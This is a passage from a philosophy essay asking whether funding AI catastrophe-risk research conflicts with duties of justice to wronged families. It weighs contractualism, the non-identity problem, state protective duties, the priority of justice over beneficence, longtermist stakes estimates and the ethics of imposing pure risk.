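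Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, roughly the view that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two, both of which concern people who exist.

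Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in such theories prevents future people from having an "existential" claim on the living. They rely on Derek Parfit's idea that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for them than never existing, so the claim would differ from an existing person's claim to a benefit. Parfit's idea helps explain how someone who exists can have benefited from being created, but it is harder to see how it gives a complaint to someone who never exists. If a couple decides against having a child, there is no child whom they have let down. Premise 2 therefore looks right for people whom extinction would prevent from existing.

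### The non-identity problem

An AI catastrophe might not end humanity. AI systems could instead take permanent control and leave people to live on for centuries in much worse conditions. Those people would exist and could complain, but their complaint faces the non-identity problem.

Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* gives the example of Hiroko, who plans to have a child but learns that she has an infection that would cause a child conceived now to be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and her child will be able to see. Many people think that she ought to wait. But a child conceived a year later would be a different child, from a different egg and sperm. Suppose Hiroko does not wait, and blindness makes her daughter's life somewhat worse, though still well worth living. The daughter cannot say that her mother should have waited for her sake, because she would never have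 existed if her mother had waited.

Large policies also change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that a split-second delay would probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. A law that slows AI development will change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and after a few generations the population will consist of different individuals than it would have otherwise. If governments ignore the danger now and people in 2300 live poorly under the control of machines, those people would almost certainly not have existed had governments acted. As long as their lives are worth living, the neglect seems to have made none of them worse off.

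Many philosophers respond by giving up the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. They can then say that governments should have chosen the future with more well-being, whoever lives in it. This explains why the neglect was bad without identifying a victim. But the duty to bring about the better future is then owed to no one who lives in it, which is what premise 2 means by beneficence.

### From a better future to an obligation

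Mogensen doubts that we have even that kind of duty. He grants that a future with happier people is better, and may be astronomically better, but he disputes the inference from what is best for the future to what we ought to do.

He argues by changing Hiroko's options. If she can have only a blind child or no child, most people think she may have the child. If she can have only a sighted child or no child, most people think she may remain childless. So she may choose a blind child over none, and none over a sighted child. Why, then, would it be wrong to choose a blind child over a sighted one?

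Mogensen does not present this as a proof, because permissions do not always combine in this way. A man may break a lunch date to save a life at great risk to himself. He may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But he may not break the lunch date to play video games. Mogensen argues that such exceptions need explaining, and he finds no good explanation in Hiroko's case. Even if she would be equally happy with or without a child, it still seems that she may have the blind child rather than none, so this permission does not seem to depend on childlessness being too much to ask of her.

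He concludes that it would be better for Hiroko to wait but that she has no obligation to do so, and he does not think higher stakes would create one. If she may make this choice once, she may make it any number of times, so the total loss of value can be arbitrarily large.

This relies on a distinction between reasons that justify an act and reasons that require it. On what Mogensen calls the Non-Requiring View, the happiness of a possible person can justify the costs of creating them but can never require anyone to create them. This fits the common belief that a couple may have a child despite the burdens, and may also decide not to. Mogensen adds an exception, which is that people have an obligation not to create lives so full of suffering that they are not worth living.

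If Mogensen is right, the prospect of a happier distant future permits the ministry to fund the research but does not require it to. The 10,000 families have a claim to their money, and he thinks that if there is no obligation when nobody else has a claim, there is certainly none when somebody does. This would help the argument from justice more than premise 2 does, because premise 2 at least allows a duty to promote future people's good.

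But people can reject the conclusion if they are more confident that Hiroko should wait than that every exception must have a known explanation. Mogensen also directs his argument mainly at efforts to raise the average well-being of future people who would probably live well anyway. The argument does not excuse allowing a catastrophe that leaves later generations with lives not worth living.

### Expected persons and their rights

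Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people have claims of justice. In his main example, the present generation can use some resources either to protect people two thousand years in the future from the worst of climate change or to give itself trivial benefits. Suppose it chooses the trivial benefits, but a generation a century from now solves the problem, so the distant people never suffer. Floris thinks the present generation has still wronged them, because it ignored their claims when it decided.

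If the wrong happens at the time of the decision, its victims must have rights at that time. Floris therefore first gives future people present rights as "expected persons", meaning persons who are sufficiently likely to exist. He compares them with the dead, whose wishes the living can respect or betray even though they no longer exist. On the non-identity problem, he follows the philosopher Rahul Kumar, who holds that what people owe someone does not depend on which individual that turns out to be. On this view, future people's complaint is that an earlier generation showed no respect for whoever would be living then, not that it made them in particular worse off.

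In the second step, Floris argues that, other things being equal, these rights are less stringent than those of people now alive. Being an expected person matters only because being a person matters, just as an opportunity to educate a poor community matters only because of the education it may lead to. Floris infers that being an actual person is more valuable and gives a higher moral status. This inequality is temporary, since future people will have full status once they exist.

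Floris limits how much follows from this, because the stringency of a right also depends on the interest it protects. The distant people's interest in escaping a ruined climate therefore outweighs a trivial benefit to the living. But when the interests are equally weighty, the living come first. For example, he thinks the resources should go to feeding people who had gone hungry for a long time if their interest were as weighty as the distant people's.

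The second step is open to doubt. An opportunity may be worth less than the thing it is an opportunity for only because it may not be realized. That is a reason to give less weight to people who may never exist, but it hardly applies to next year's babies, most of whom are almost certain to exist. Floris leaves open whether status rises with the probability of existing or is the same for everyone above some threshold.

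His first step is the stronger objection to premise 2, because it turns some duties to future people into duties of justice. But the rights he mentions, such as those to a sustainable environment and sufficient resources, are of use only to people who come to exist. It is unclear whether an expected person also has a right to become an actual one. His account therefore better supports a duty of justice to prevent a catastrophe that would leave later generations in misery than one that would prevent them from existing.

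### People who are already alive

None of these difficulties arises for people who already exist. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, argued that people who worry about AI should stop opening with the far future, since a misaligned system "might kill you and everyone you know" within decades. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, writes that the race to build superintelligence affects his chance of living to 65. He is an identifiable person with an address and a government, and his complaint would not depend on any theory about the unborn.

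In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that an appeal to living people's interests could backfire, because they might notice how much AI could do for them and want it sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has since worked out this line of thought. He supposes that people have on average 40 years left to live, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching the system now carries a probability x of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy as long as

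(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three. Bostrom's later models allow for safety improving over time, and they often favour waiting, though usually for less than ten years. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct view all things considered.

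Bostrom's calculation is mainly an argument against long delays to AI. Research that makes a system safer without delaying it also improves the odds in his model, and the ministry could fund such research. The calculation also measures how much people would gain on average, which is different from what anyone owes them. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would very probably help him.

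People alive today may have a strong interest in protection without having a right to it from everyone who could help. A bystander who can easily pull a drowning child out of a pond may owe it to that child to do so, although Barrett counts even this as beneficence. A foundation deciding whether to fund research on preventing an AI catastrophe is in a different position, because thousands of other donors could pay for the same research and none of them can be confident of saving anyone. If the foundation buys malaria nets instead, it does not seem to have wronged Häggström.

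### What a state owes its residents

States have a different relation to the people they govern, as flood defence shows. Nobody causes a storm surge, yet under Dutch standards in force since 2017, everyone living behind a dike should by 2050 have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. The standard applies to each person, so the government cannot meet it by giving Rotterdam extra protection and neglecting a thinly populated polder. This makes protection look like something the state owes to each resident. The European Court of Human Rights similarly held in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to maintain defences and warn residents before mudslides struck Tyrnauz in 2000.

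Policing is a closer comparison because the danger comes from other people. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the same court held that the authorities must take reasonable measures when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life from someone else's crimes. The state, unlike a neighbour, has this duty partly because it taxes residents for their protection and restricts their use of force to protect themselves. Similarly, a resident who fears a company's new AI model may not break into the data centre and switch it off, so she depends on the government to inspect the company and, if necessary, stop it.

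American courts have been less willing to recognise such a duty. In *Warren v. District of Columbia* (1981), the court held that women who had called the police while intruders were in their house could not sue over the failure to help them, because the police owe their services to the public at large. This would make police protection an undirected duty, much like the duty in premise 2. But the court was deciding who could claim damages, and there are practical reasons to limit such claims. Few people would conclude that the police had not wronged these women.

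The danger from AI also differs from the danger in *Osman* because it threatens everyone at once and much of it may come from abroad. Climate change has both features. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European court held that the Swiss government had violated residents' rights by doing too little about climate change, although Switzerland produces only a tiny share of the world's emissions. The court allowed an association to bring the claim but ruled that the individual women who had joined the claim did not qualify as victims. By this reasoning, a state can owe its residents protection against a shared danger even when no individual resident can show that the failure affected her in particular.

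A duty to take reasonable measures to prepare for pandemics cannot require a government to spend without limit, so cost matters too. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use. The programme would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, at about $2.2 million each, well below the $7 million at the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a life saved. Even with future benefits heavily discounted, the programme is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans already alive.

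Passing this test does not make the programme a duty of justice. A new bypass may pass it too, and a government that decides not to build one has not wronged the drivers. But if residents do have a claim to reasonable protection, the figures make it hard for the government to argue that protection is too expensive. The figures are less reliable for AI than for pandemics. Shulman and Thornley can cite a frequency for pandemics as damaging as COVID-19, about once a century, but no AI catastrophe has yet occurred. AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the programme's cost, so it is hard to infer from the total how much protection that money would buy.

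Schmidt and Barrett also connect pandemic preparedness with justice by noting that COVID-19 caused unnecessary death, illness and poverty, and that such burdens tend to fall most heavily on people who are already disadvantaged. A state that fails to prepare may therefore treat some residents unfairly compared with others. This reason for preparing would largely disappear in a catastrophe that killed everybody, though it would apply to one that wealthier people were more likely to survive.

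### How much protection justice requires

A state's protective duty covers only part of the good that the ministry's research would do. If the ministry serves a country of 18 million people, lowering everyone's risk of death by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 people worldwide, 18 of whom are its residents. The state does not tax or police people elsewhere, so they lack the residents' particular claim to its protection. Schmidt and Barrett describe a similar limit in theories of distributive justice. Michael Blake and Laura Valentini, for example, hold that people owe egalitarian justice only to those with whom they share coercive institutions.

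Schmidt and Barrett caution that injustice to the living may not justify the weight longtermists give to tiny reductions in extinction risk, and this also applies here. Much of that weight comes from the size of the future population. If we count 10^14 future people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion is worth 100 lives in expectation, but if we count only the 8 billion people now alive, it is worth less than a hundredth of a life. Schmidt and Barrett add that injustice to the living may not explain why extinction would be much worse than a disaster from which humanity could recover. For the people at risk, a catastrophe that kills 99% of them is almost as bad as one that kills them all.

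The caution limits the weight of a claim to protection, but the claim is still one of justice. The Dutch flood standard suggests, however, that residents do not have a claim to every small reduction in risk. It leaves each person with a yearly risk of up to 1 in 100,000, ten times the reduction that the ministry could buy. If the state had already brought the danger from AI down to that level, it would wrong nobody by declining to fund the research. If it had done almost nothing, residents could fairly complain about its policy as a whole, though probably not about its refusal to fund this one project.

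Premise 2 therefore holds for foundations, private donors and others who neither created the danger nor have a special responsibility for the people it threatens. It also holds for states with respect to living foreigners and people who would never come to exist. It is doubtful for future people who will exist but may live badly, since Floris gives them weaker rights and, on Mogensen's argument, they would lack most claims to a better life. It is false where a state has not given its own living residents reasonable protection. If the ministry's government has not done so, it already owes some of what the research would achieve to its residents, including the 10,000 families.

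## Whether justice takes priority over beneficence

For a foundation, or for a state that already gives its residents reasonable protection, lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe is still only a matter of beneficence. So whether claims like those of the 10,000 families come first depends on premise 3, that duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence. Many political philosophers assume some version of this premise, but the versions differ greatly in strength.

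### Absolute, threshold and typical priority

Rawls wrote that people must reform or abolish an unjust law or institution, however efficient it is, just as they must give up a false theory, however elegant it is. Taken literally, this gives justice absolute priority over beneficence, because only the need to avoid a greater injustice can excuse an injustice. The ministry would have to repay the families even if the research were certain to save all 8 billion people alive, including the families. Rawls did not believe anything so extreme, since he admitted at once that he had put the point too strongly. He was also writing about a society's main institutions, not about how a ministry should spend a surplus.

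A more moderate view, which could be called threshold priority, puts justice first unless respecting it would lead to disaster. Philosophers often associate this view with Robert Nozick, the American libertarian who wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even to bring about more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* traces his reasoning to a point he shared with Rawls, that persons are separate. Someone may sensibly put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person has the pain and gets the benefit. But when officials make one citizen suffer for the greater gain of others, the loss and the gain fall to different people. A utilitarian can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that smaller total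 losses are better whoever bears them, and that this does not require imagining society as one large person.

It is less clear that Nozick accepted a threshold. Barrett writes that even Nozick lets rights give way to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". But in the relevant footnote, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson quotes in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Nozick only raises this possibility and says he hopes largely to avoid the issue. Thomson also notes that he seems willing to cause one person slight discomfort to spare 10,000 animals excruciating pain, which suggests that minor rights give way fairly easily. Yet when he argues against redistributive taxation, he seems to treat property rights as if nothing could outweigh them.

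Nozick also recognizes few rights. They protect life, liberty, property and contract, so they cover the money that the Dutch tax authority took from families. They do not include a right to fair consideration for a job, so an employer whose software marks down Black applicants would violate none of them. Nozick's theory has the firmest constraints, but they protect rather few victims of AI bias.

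The weakest view is typical priority, on which claims of justice usually outweigh claims of beneficence, but only because of what is usually at stake. In an unusual case, beneficence can outweigh justice. This view is much easier to defend than absolute priority, but under it the argument from justice establishes only a presumption in favour of the families.

### Barrett's case against priority in principle

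Barrett asks whether any of the features that supposedly set justice apart would explain why it must come first. He starts with enforceability and rejects it because people may sometimes enforce beneficence too, as when they force the unwilling bystander to save the child drowning in the pond. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan disagrees. She holds that only duties not to interfere with others are enforceable, and argues that anyone who forced the bystander into the pond would owe him the cost of cleaning his clothes. Barrett sides with Christian Barry and Emily McTernan, who reply that someone who knew the child was drowning and refused to help can hardly demand compensation, and if anything owes it to whoever had to force him. Flanigan also accepts that, all things considered, one ought to force him, which is enough for Barrett's argument.

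Another defence of priority rules out conflict between the two duties by definition. Gilabert's *Justice and Beneficence* endorses the common view that justice has logical priority because it settles what belongs to whom, while beneficence concerns what people do with their own property. On this view, which resembles Cicero's, the ministry cannot be beneficent with money that belongs to the families.

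Barrett answers with an example in which he hacks into a billionaire's bank account, takes the money the billionaire would have spent on a yacht, and gives it to effective charities. This may be unjust and wrong, but the donation still seems beneficent. Someone could define "beneficent" to exclude it, but people would still want to know whether the good done outweighs the theft. Gilabert himself warns against ending debates about justice by "definitional fiat", and Barrett asks him to apply the same rule to beneficence.

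Barrett's example of a government that must choose between paying reparations and funding institutions that do far more good raises the same problem. A defender of logical priority would say that there is no conflict, because the money was never the government's to give. Barrett finds this a poor reason for refusing to fund the institutions, and it would apply equally if they did a million times as much good. Still, the appeal to ownership is partly right. Money that the government owes to particular citizens is not its own, and that may count heavily against funding the institutions even if it cannot settle the matter alone.

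### The promise and the eccentric billionaire

The most important step in Barrett's argument comes from the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who argues that a duty's form does not determine its strength. A perfect duty may give only a weak reason each time it applies, and an imperfect duty may give a very strong one.

Suppose you have promised to meet someone at noon, and on the way you see a child drowning in a shallow pond. You should obviously save the child and arrive late, although keeping a promise is a perfect duty and helping strangers is usually considered an imperfect one. A critic may object that the duty to save this child is also perfect. Barrett therefore offers a second case, in which a billionaire stops you on your way and promises to give a million dollars to effective charities if you stay and chat. At Barrett's figure of about $4,500 to save a life, the donation would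 save some 220 people. The person waiting for you could complain of being wronged if you stayed, but none of those 220 people could if you walked on.

Barrett thinks you should stay. Anyone who disagrees can imagine a more trivial appointment or a larger donation, and at some point beneficence will take priority. The person you kept waiting has a real complaint, but Goodin thinks you can answer it fully by showing that something more morally important was at stake.

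This is a good argument against absolute priority, but it does not show that owing something to a particular person adds no weight, because missing an appointment is a very minor wrong. Suppose you owe Ann $100, and a stranger would benefit from the money as much as she would. Nearly everyone thinks you should pay Ann. The stakes are equal, so the debt must make the difference. Premise 3 therefore seems true for duties with similar stakes, but this example does not show how much larger the stakes of beneficence must be to outweigh a debt.

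### Rights and institutions

Goodin's point also applies to rights, because a claim-right is only the other side of a directed duty. Appealing to rights therefore does not by itself give justice priority. If rights are especially strong, this must be because of what they protect. Barrett accepts that some rights may work as side constraints in all but disastrous cases, but he denies that this is true of everything people count as justice, such as a fair distribution of opportunities or freedom from unequal social relations. It could be worth making a distribution slightly less fair to make people much better off.

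Claims against biased AI vary in the same way. If the state wrongly seizes a family's benefit, the family's claim looks like a side constraint. An applicant whose chance of a job falls by one or two percentage points because a model is biased against his name has also suffered an injustice, but it is harder to believe that only a disaster could outweigh it. Anyone who gives both claims the same near-absolute protection would need to explain why.

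Some philosophers defend the priority of justice by assigning justice to institutions and beneficence to individuals. Barrett thinks this is the reverse of what it should be, because imperfect duties such as beneficence benefit most from institutions. When individuals choose whom to help and when, they put it off, and some people in need get help twice while others get none. A government can solve both problems by taxing people and coordinating the help. Research that lowers the risk of a catastrophe is a good example of work that needs such support, since it protects everyone and each donor has reason to hope that somebody else will pay.

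Barrett suspects that the priority of justice is appealing partly because the word "justice" is ambiguous, as Aristotle noticed. It can mean the whole of virtue towards other people or, more narrowly, fair distribution and rectification. Justice in the wide sense does come first, but only because it includes everything that people ought to do for one another, including beneficence. A critic of spending on AI safety who appeals to the supreme importance of justice must rely on the narrow sense, and it is much less obvious that justice in that sense comes first.

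### How often the stakes of beneficence are high

A defender of justice might accept all this and still hold that justice typically takes priority. Barrett replies that the stakes for beneficence are enormous in several of the largest problems institutions face. In 2017 nearly 700 million people lived on less than $1.90 a day. Saving the life of one of them costs about $4,500, while the US government will spend about $10 million to save an American life. American farms slaughter about 9 billion chickens and 120 million pigs a year, nearly all of them raised in factory farms. Barrett regards human extinction as the clearest case, because philosophers have tried to treat poverty and animal suffering as matters of justice but cannot easily do the same for people who would never exist. For the sake of those people, beneficence may even give institutions reason to take precautions that do little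 for the living, such as fail-safes to stop a near-extinction from becoming a complete one.

These examples show that beneficence is often important. To show that it often *outweighs* justice, we must compare what the same money would do in each use. By the end of 2025, the Dutch state had paid €1.7 billion in compensation. At $4,500 a life, that money could have saved more than 370,000 people in poor countries, if the cost per life did not rise with so much spending. Yet few people would conclude that the state should have spent the money it owed the families on malaria nets.

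This may not show that justice has strong priority, because the Dutch state could afford to do both. Had it paid for the nets by leaving the families uncompensated, some 44,000 victims would have borne the whole cost of a good cause that 18 million people could have shared. That would have been unfair however valuable the nets were. Compensation claims may therefore seem as strong as they do partly because governments hardly ever have to choose between compensation and saving lives. The ministry with one spare budget does have to choose, so its case is a better test of priority, though it is less realistic about how governments work.

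### What defenders of priority can answer

Laura Valentini's defence of the priority of justice starts from the role the idea of justice plays in political debate. She asks why philosophers would "obsess so much about it" if justice were only one value among many, with no special power to create rights. Barrett replies, "Why, indeed?" Valentini's observation helps explain why people use the word "justice" for claims they consider especially serious, but it does not show that each such claim outweighs a much larger good.

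Gilabert claims only that demands of justice "normally override" other considerations, and he allows that they depend partly on how burdensome they are to meet. In one example, Federico must repay a loan tomorrow and could raise the money only by selling everything he has and gambling the proceeds at a casino tonight. Gilabert thinks Federico need not do this, and that in such cases it may be right to reduce, delay or cancel a debt. A duty can give way and still be a duty of justice. Gilabert also notes that duties of justice differ in weight, as in Rawls's theory, where equal basic liberties come before economic fairness. So someone who defends the priority of justice can treat duties concerning the most serious injustices as very stringent without treating every unfair advantage that way.

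He also relies on a wide conception of justice, arguing that duties of justice can be positive and can be imperfect. A government may owe its citizens new health programmes even though it has some choice about which to create. Children from destitute families may be entitled to the part of a billionaire's income that would pay for their schooling. If these are duties of justice, many of Barrett's high-stakes examples no longer count against the priority of justice, because they are conflicts between demands of justice.

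This answer protects premise 3 but puts premise 2 at risk. If strangers can have a claim of justice to schooling from someone who never harmed them, it is hard to see why they could not also have a claim of justice to protection from being killed by an AI system. A supporter of the argument from justice therefore has to choose between a narrow and a wide conception of justice. On the narrow conception, AI safety remains a matter of beneficence, but there are many cases in which far more is at stake in duties of beneficence than in duties of justice. Justice takes priority more often on the wide conception, but some AI safety work then becomes a matter of justice too.

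David Miller's exception for extreme emergencies seems to cover averting mass death, so his view gives the argument from justice only limited support. Miller could answer that a bystander at a pond can be almost certain of saving the child, whereas the ministry's research has only a one-in-a-million chance of saving anyone. That is a good answer, but it relies on the probability of success, not on the difference between justice and humanity.

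### Stakes-sensitivity

Longtermists have a more general argument for putting the largest problems first. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that moral constraints and permissions tend to matter less as the value at stake increases. Under their principle, one ought to choose an option close to the best if three conditions hold: the stakes are very high, there are no serious side constraints, and people's permission to favour their own lives and projects is "comparatively minor".

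One argument that beneficence can outweigh justice when the stakes are high appeals to familiar cases. Kant held that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most people object that he ignored how much was at stake. In wartime, people lose many freedoms they usually have, such as living with their families and avoiding serious danger. Governments also tend to reason more about consequences than private individuals do, perhaps because their decisions affect more people.

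The principle applies only when there is no serious side constraint, so it does not require anyone to override one. Greaves and MacAskill say that it is compatible with an absolute ban on torture, and they deny that longtermism could justify atrocities such as those of the French Revolution. They argue that near-absolute prohibitions are more plausible for wrongs of that kind, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good.

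So the principle cannot by itself justify leaving an injustice in place. If keeping the families' money violates a serious side constraint, the principle does not apply to the ministry's decision. If keeping the money violates no such constraint, the principle may favour the research, but only because someone has already judged that the families' claim is not serious enough to rule that out. The principle applies more directly to a charitable foundation that owes nothing to anyone and is choosing between grants for AI safety and grants to help people whom other organisations' biased software has rejected. Greaves and MacAskill think their argument is clearest for this kind of choice, where a donor has a fixed sum to give away.

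Schmidt and Barrett adapt the argument to institutions and drop the condition about side constraints. In their version, very high stakes largely outweigh non-consequentialist considerations, including justice, so the choice of institutions depends mostly on consequences. This premise could justify leaving the families unpaid. Schmidt and Barrett find the premise intuitive in wars and natural disasters, but note that many people find the whole argument hard to accept.

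Their emergency cases support a weaker claim than the premise allows. Thomson imagines a child who will soon die without a drug. The only supply is in a locked box on your back porch, and nobody can reach you to ask for it. She thinks other people may break the box open and give the child the drug, but must afterwards offer to pay at least some of what this cost you. She distinguishes infringing a right, which is doing what the right forbids, from violating it, which is doing so wrongly. The child's need justifies infringing your rights over the box and the drug, but you still have those rights, which is why the rescuers owe you something.

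By the same reasoning, high stakes might let the ministry postpone repaying the families but not cancel the debt. But unlike the child's illness, the risk of an AI catastrophe will not be over by the end of the week, and there may be another worthwhile project next year and the year after. If high stakes justify postponing repayment each time, the families will never get their money, even though nobody decides to cancel the debt. To be defensible, a delay would need an end date or a commitment to repay the families before funding the next project.

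### Whether beneficence is limited by its nature

Stakes-sensitivity assumes that the duty to do good grows with the amount of good available. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh rejects this in her talk *Against a Duty to Make the Future Go Best* (2026). She thinks the duty to help is limited from the start, and she criticises the view that it begins as unlimited and is then reduced to a bearable level by permissions to live one's own life. On her view, people must help others often enough, but they have no general duty to choose what helps most, even when that option would require little sacrifice.

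She draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, who holds that a beneficent person helps this neighbour or supports that cause because each matters in its own way, not to increase the total good in the world. On this view, a donor who regularly pays for legal help for people harmed by biased software would have done what beneficence requires and would have no duty to switch to AI safety, however large the possible benefits. This supports premise 3 in an unusual way, because if beneficence never requires anyone to do what is best, its demands cannot grow with the stakes until they outweigh a duty of justice.

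The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell finds this much too permissive. He imagines someone whose finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning person, and who could press it without any sacrifice. It would be indecent to refuse because one is committed to the cause of music and saving this person would not advance it. Chappell then adds a second button that supports the arts and supposes that only whichever button is pressed first will work. Some people may now think it permissible to choose the arts over one life. But if the first button would instead prevent a genocide, choosing the arts is indecent again. So permissions to follow one's own interests seem to weaken as the stakes rise, as the longtermist says.

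Unruh's view is hard to maintain when helping requires no sacrifice. She can say that a person who lets the swimmer drown has failed to help often enough, but someone who saved ten people last week has helped often enough, and it would still be appalling for them to let an eleventh drown. Her view is more plausible when every option requires a sacrifice and is worthwhile, as when a donor chooses between two good charities.

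Chappell also objects to Unruh's focus on duty. He argues that even if nobody has a *duty* to do more good, doing more good is better, other things being equal, and a good person cares about more than the minimum that morality requires. Unruh answers that if sacrifices for present people and for future people both go beyond duty, it is unclear what difference the higher stakes make. They seem partly to be discussing different things. Chappell is describing what someone choosing well would choose, and Unruh is describing what a person may be blamed for not choosing. Chappell's point matters for the ministry because Goodin allows the ministry to answer the families by showing that something morally more important was at stake, and that need not be a duty.

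Individuals also have a stronger claim to latitude than governments do. A violinist may care more about music than about malaria, but a ministry has no personal interests of this kind. Schmidt and Barrett argue that there is less reason to worry about demanding too much of institutions, and they cite Goodin's view that legislators, unlike private citizens, should set their personal attachments aside. So even if Unruh is right about donors, a government with money to spare may need a better reason for choosing the smaller benefit.

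### Hupfer's dilemma

If the stakes of the far future are as large as longtermists think, they might always outweigh the interests of people alive today. Hupfer calls this the Far-Future Priority Objection in *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*. A single decision to fund asteroid defence instead of bednets may not seriously harm anyone, but if governments and donors repeatedly make that choice, they may neglect the people in greatest need, especially in poor countries.

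Hupfer compares this to a law that does not mention a minority, Group X, but gradually directs money that would have gone to Group X to its better-off neighbours. Ten years later Group X is much worse off, and one could reasonably say that the law has seriously harmed it. A longtermist may want to prevent such outcomes with a ban on seriously harming present people. Hupfer replies that an absolute ban would rule out repeatedly giving priority to the future, which undermines longtermism. If high stakes can override the ban, she argues, they always will, because there could be tens of trillions of future people.

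The comparison with Group X is more convincing for people who already had a claim to the money. A law that takes away payments Group X was due clearly harms them, but it is less obvious that a law ending voluntary gifts harms anyone, even though the effect on their lives may be the same. The families in the ministry's case are due the money, so the objection applies more strongly to them than to the next recipients of a donor's bednets.

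The dilemma also leaves out some intermediate positions. A ban could allow exceptions only when there is no other way to get most of the benefit, which is close to what Greaves and MacAskill say about atrocities. A government that can fund AI safety by postponing a motorway would then have no excuse for keeping money from people it has wronged. Or the ban could apply to the whole pattern of decisions, so that present people may lose sometimes but not every time. Hupfer rejects several principles that would sometimes give present people priority, on the ground that they abandon basic tenets of longtermism. That might trouble a strong longtermist, but someone who thinks the far future is one important concern among several could easily accept such a rule.

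Her claim that the stakes will always override the ban relies on Greaves and MacAskill's figures for what $100 achieves. Spending it on bednets saves 0.025 lives, or one life for every $4,000. Spending it on the far future adds 300,000 lives through asteroid work, 200 million through pandemic preparedness, or one trillion through preventing an AI takeover. She reports these figures correctly, but they come from the main estimate, which assumes 10^24 future people. Greaves and MacAskill also give results for two smaller populations.

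| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people (main) | 10^18 (low) | 10^14 (restricted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term lives saved) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The main estimate gives weight to the possibility that humanity settles other planets or that huge numbers of conscious digital beings exist. The restricted estimate assumes that neither will happen. On the restricted estimate, asteroid detection does far less good than bednets, and pandemic preparedness does slightly less, but work on AI still does 4,000 times as much good as bednets.

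The AI figure also has the least evidence behind it. The asteroid estimate starts from a known rate of large impacts, but Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists for AI safety. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious compared with the 1–10% that experts tend to give. They also assume that $1 billion, spent well, would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. On these assumptions, the $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. If the true effect were a thousand times smaller, $100 would still add 0.1 lives on the restricted estimate, four times as many as the same amount spent on bednets would save.

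Nearly all of those lives belong to possible future people. If these people count fully, the stakes are high enough to override almost any claim of the living. But if only people now alive count, $100 spent on AI work saves at most 0.008 lives, about a third as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

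## Why exposing people to risk can wrong them

The ministry, the foundation and the donor all have to decide whether to reduce a danger that someone else created. But the main reply to the argument from justice concerns whoever creates the danger, and it relies on the claim that people can wrong others merely by exposing them to a risk. Most people accept this claim about drunk drivers, but it is hard to say what complaint someone has against a drunk driver who never harms them.

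### The gun that did not fire

Maheshwari (2024) gives a version of the standard example in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking*. Bill finds Joe asleep and, just for fun, puts a gun to his head and pulls the trigger. There is a one-in-six chance that this will kill Joe, but the gun does not fire. Suppose also that Joe never finds out and spends the day exactly as he would have anyway. Nearly everyone thinks that Bill has wronged Joe, but Joe does not seem to have lost anything.

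This is a pure risk, one that never turns into harm. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the case of the drug in the locked box, distinguished pure risks from those that end in harm in "Imposing Risks" (1985), and later writers took the problem from her. If Bill had killed Joe, his act would have been wrong because of what it did to Joe. That can't explain why the act is wrong when the gun fails to fire. Yet Bill did the same thing in either case, and it would be odd if luck decided whether he acted wrongly. The philosophers Tom Parr and Adam Slavny, whom Maheshwari quotes, hold that people who impose risks do wrong "when they cast the dice", whether or not harm follows.

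A utilitarian would say that Bill's act was bad because it carried an expected one sixth of a death, which a moment's fun does not outweigh. But the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that this calculation leaves out who bears the danger. The result would be the same if Bill had held the gun to his own head, so it cannot show that he wronged Joe.

Some philosophers hold instead that a risk is itself a harm. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein, for example, argues that exposing someone to a risk harms them by frustrating their preference not to be at risk. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, people can claim compensation in tort law only for a foreseeable loss or harm, so many more actions would call for compensation if every risk counted as a harm.

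However, Joe may not need to show that he was harmed. If a neighbour lets himself into your house while you are away, sits in your armchair for an hour and leaves no trace, he has wronged you without making you worse off. Several of the main accounts of pure risk are attempts to identify a wrong of this kind.

### What Joe could complain of

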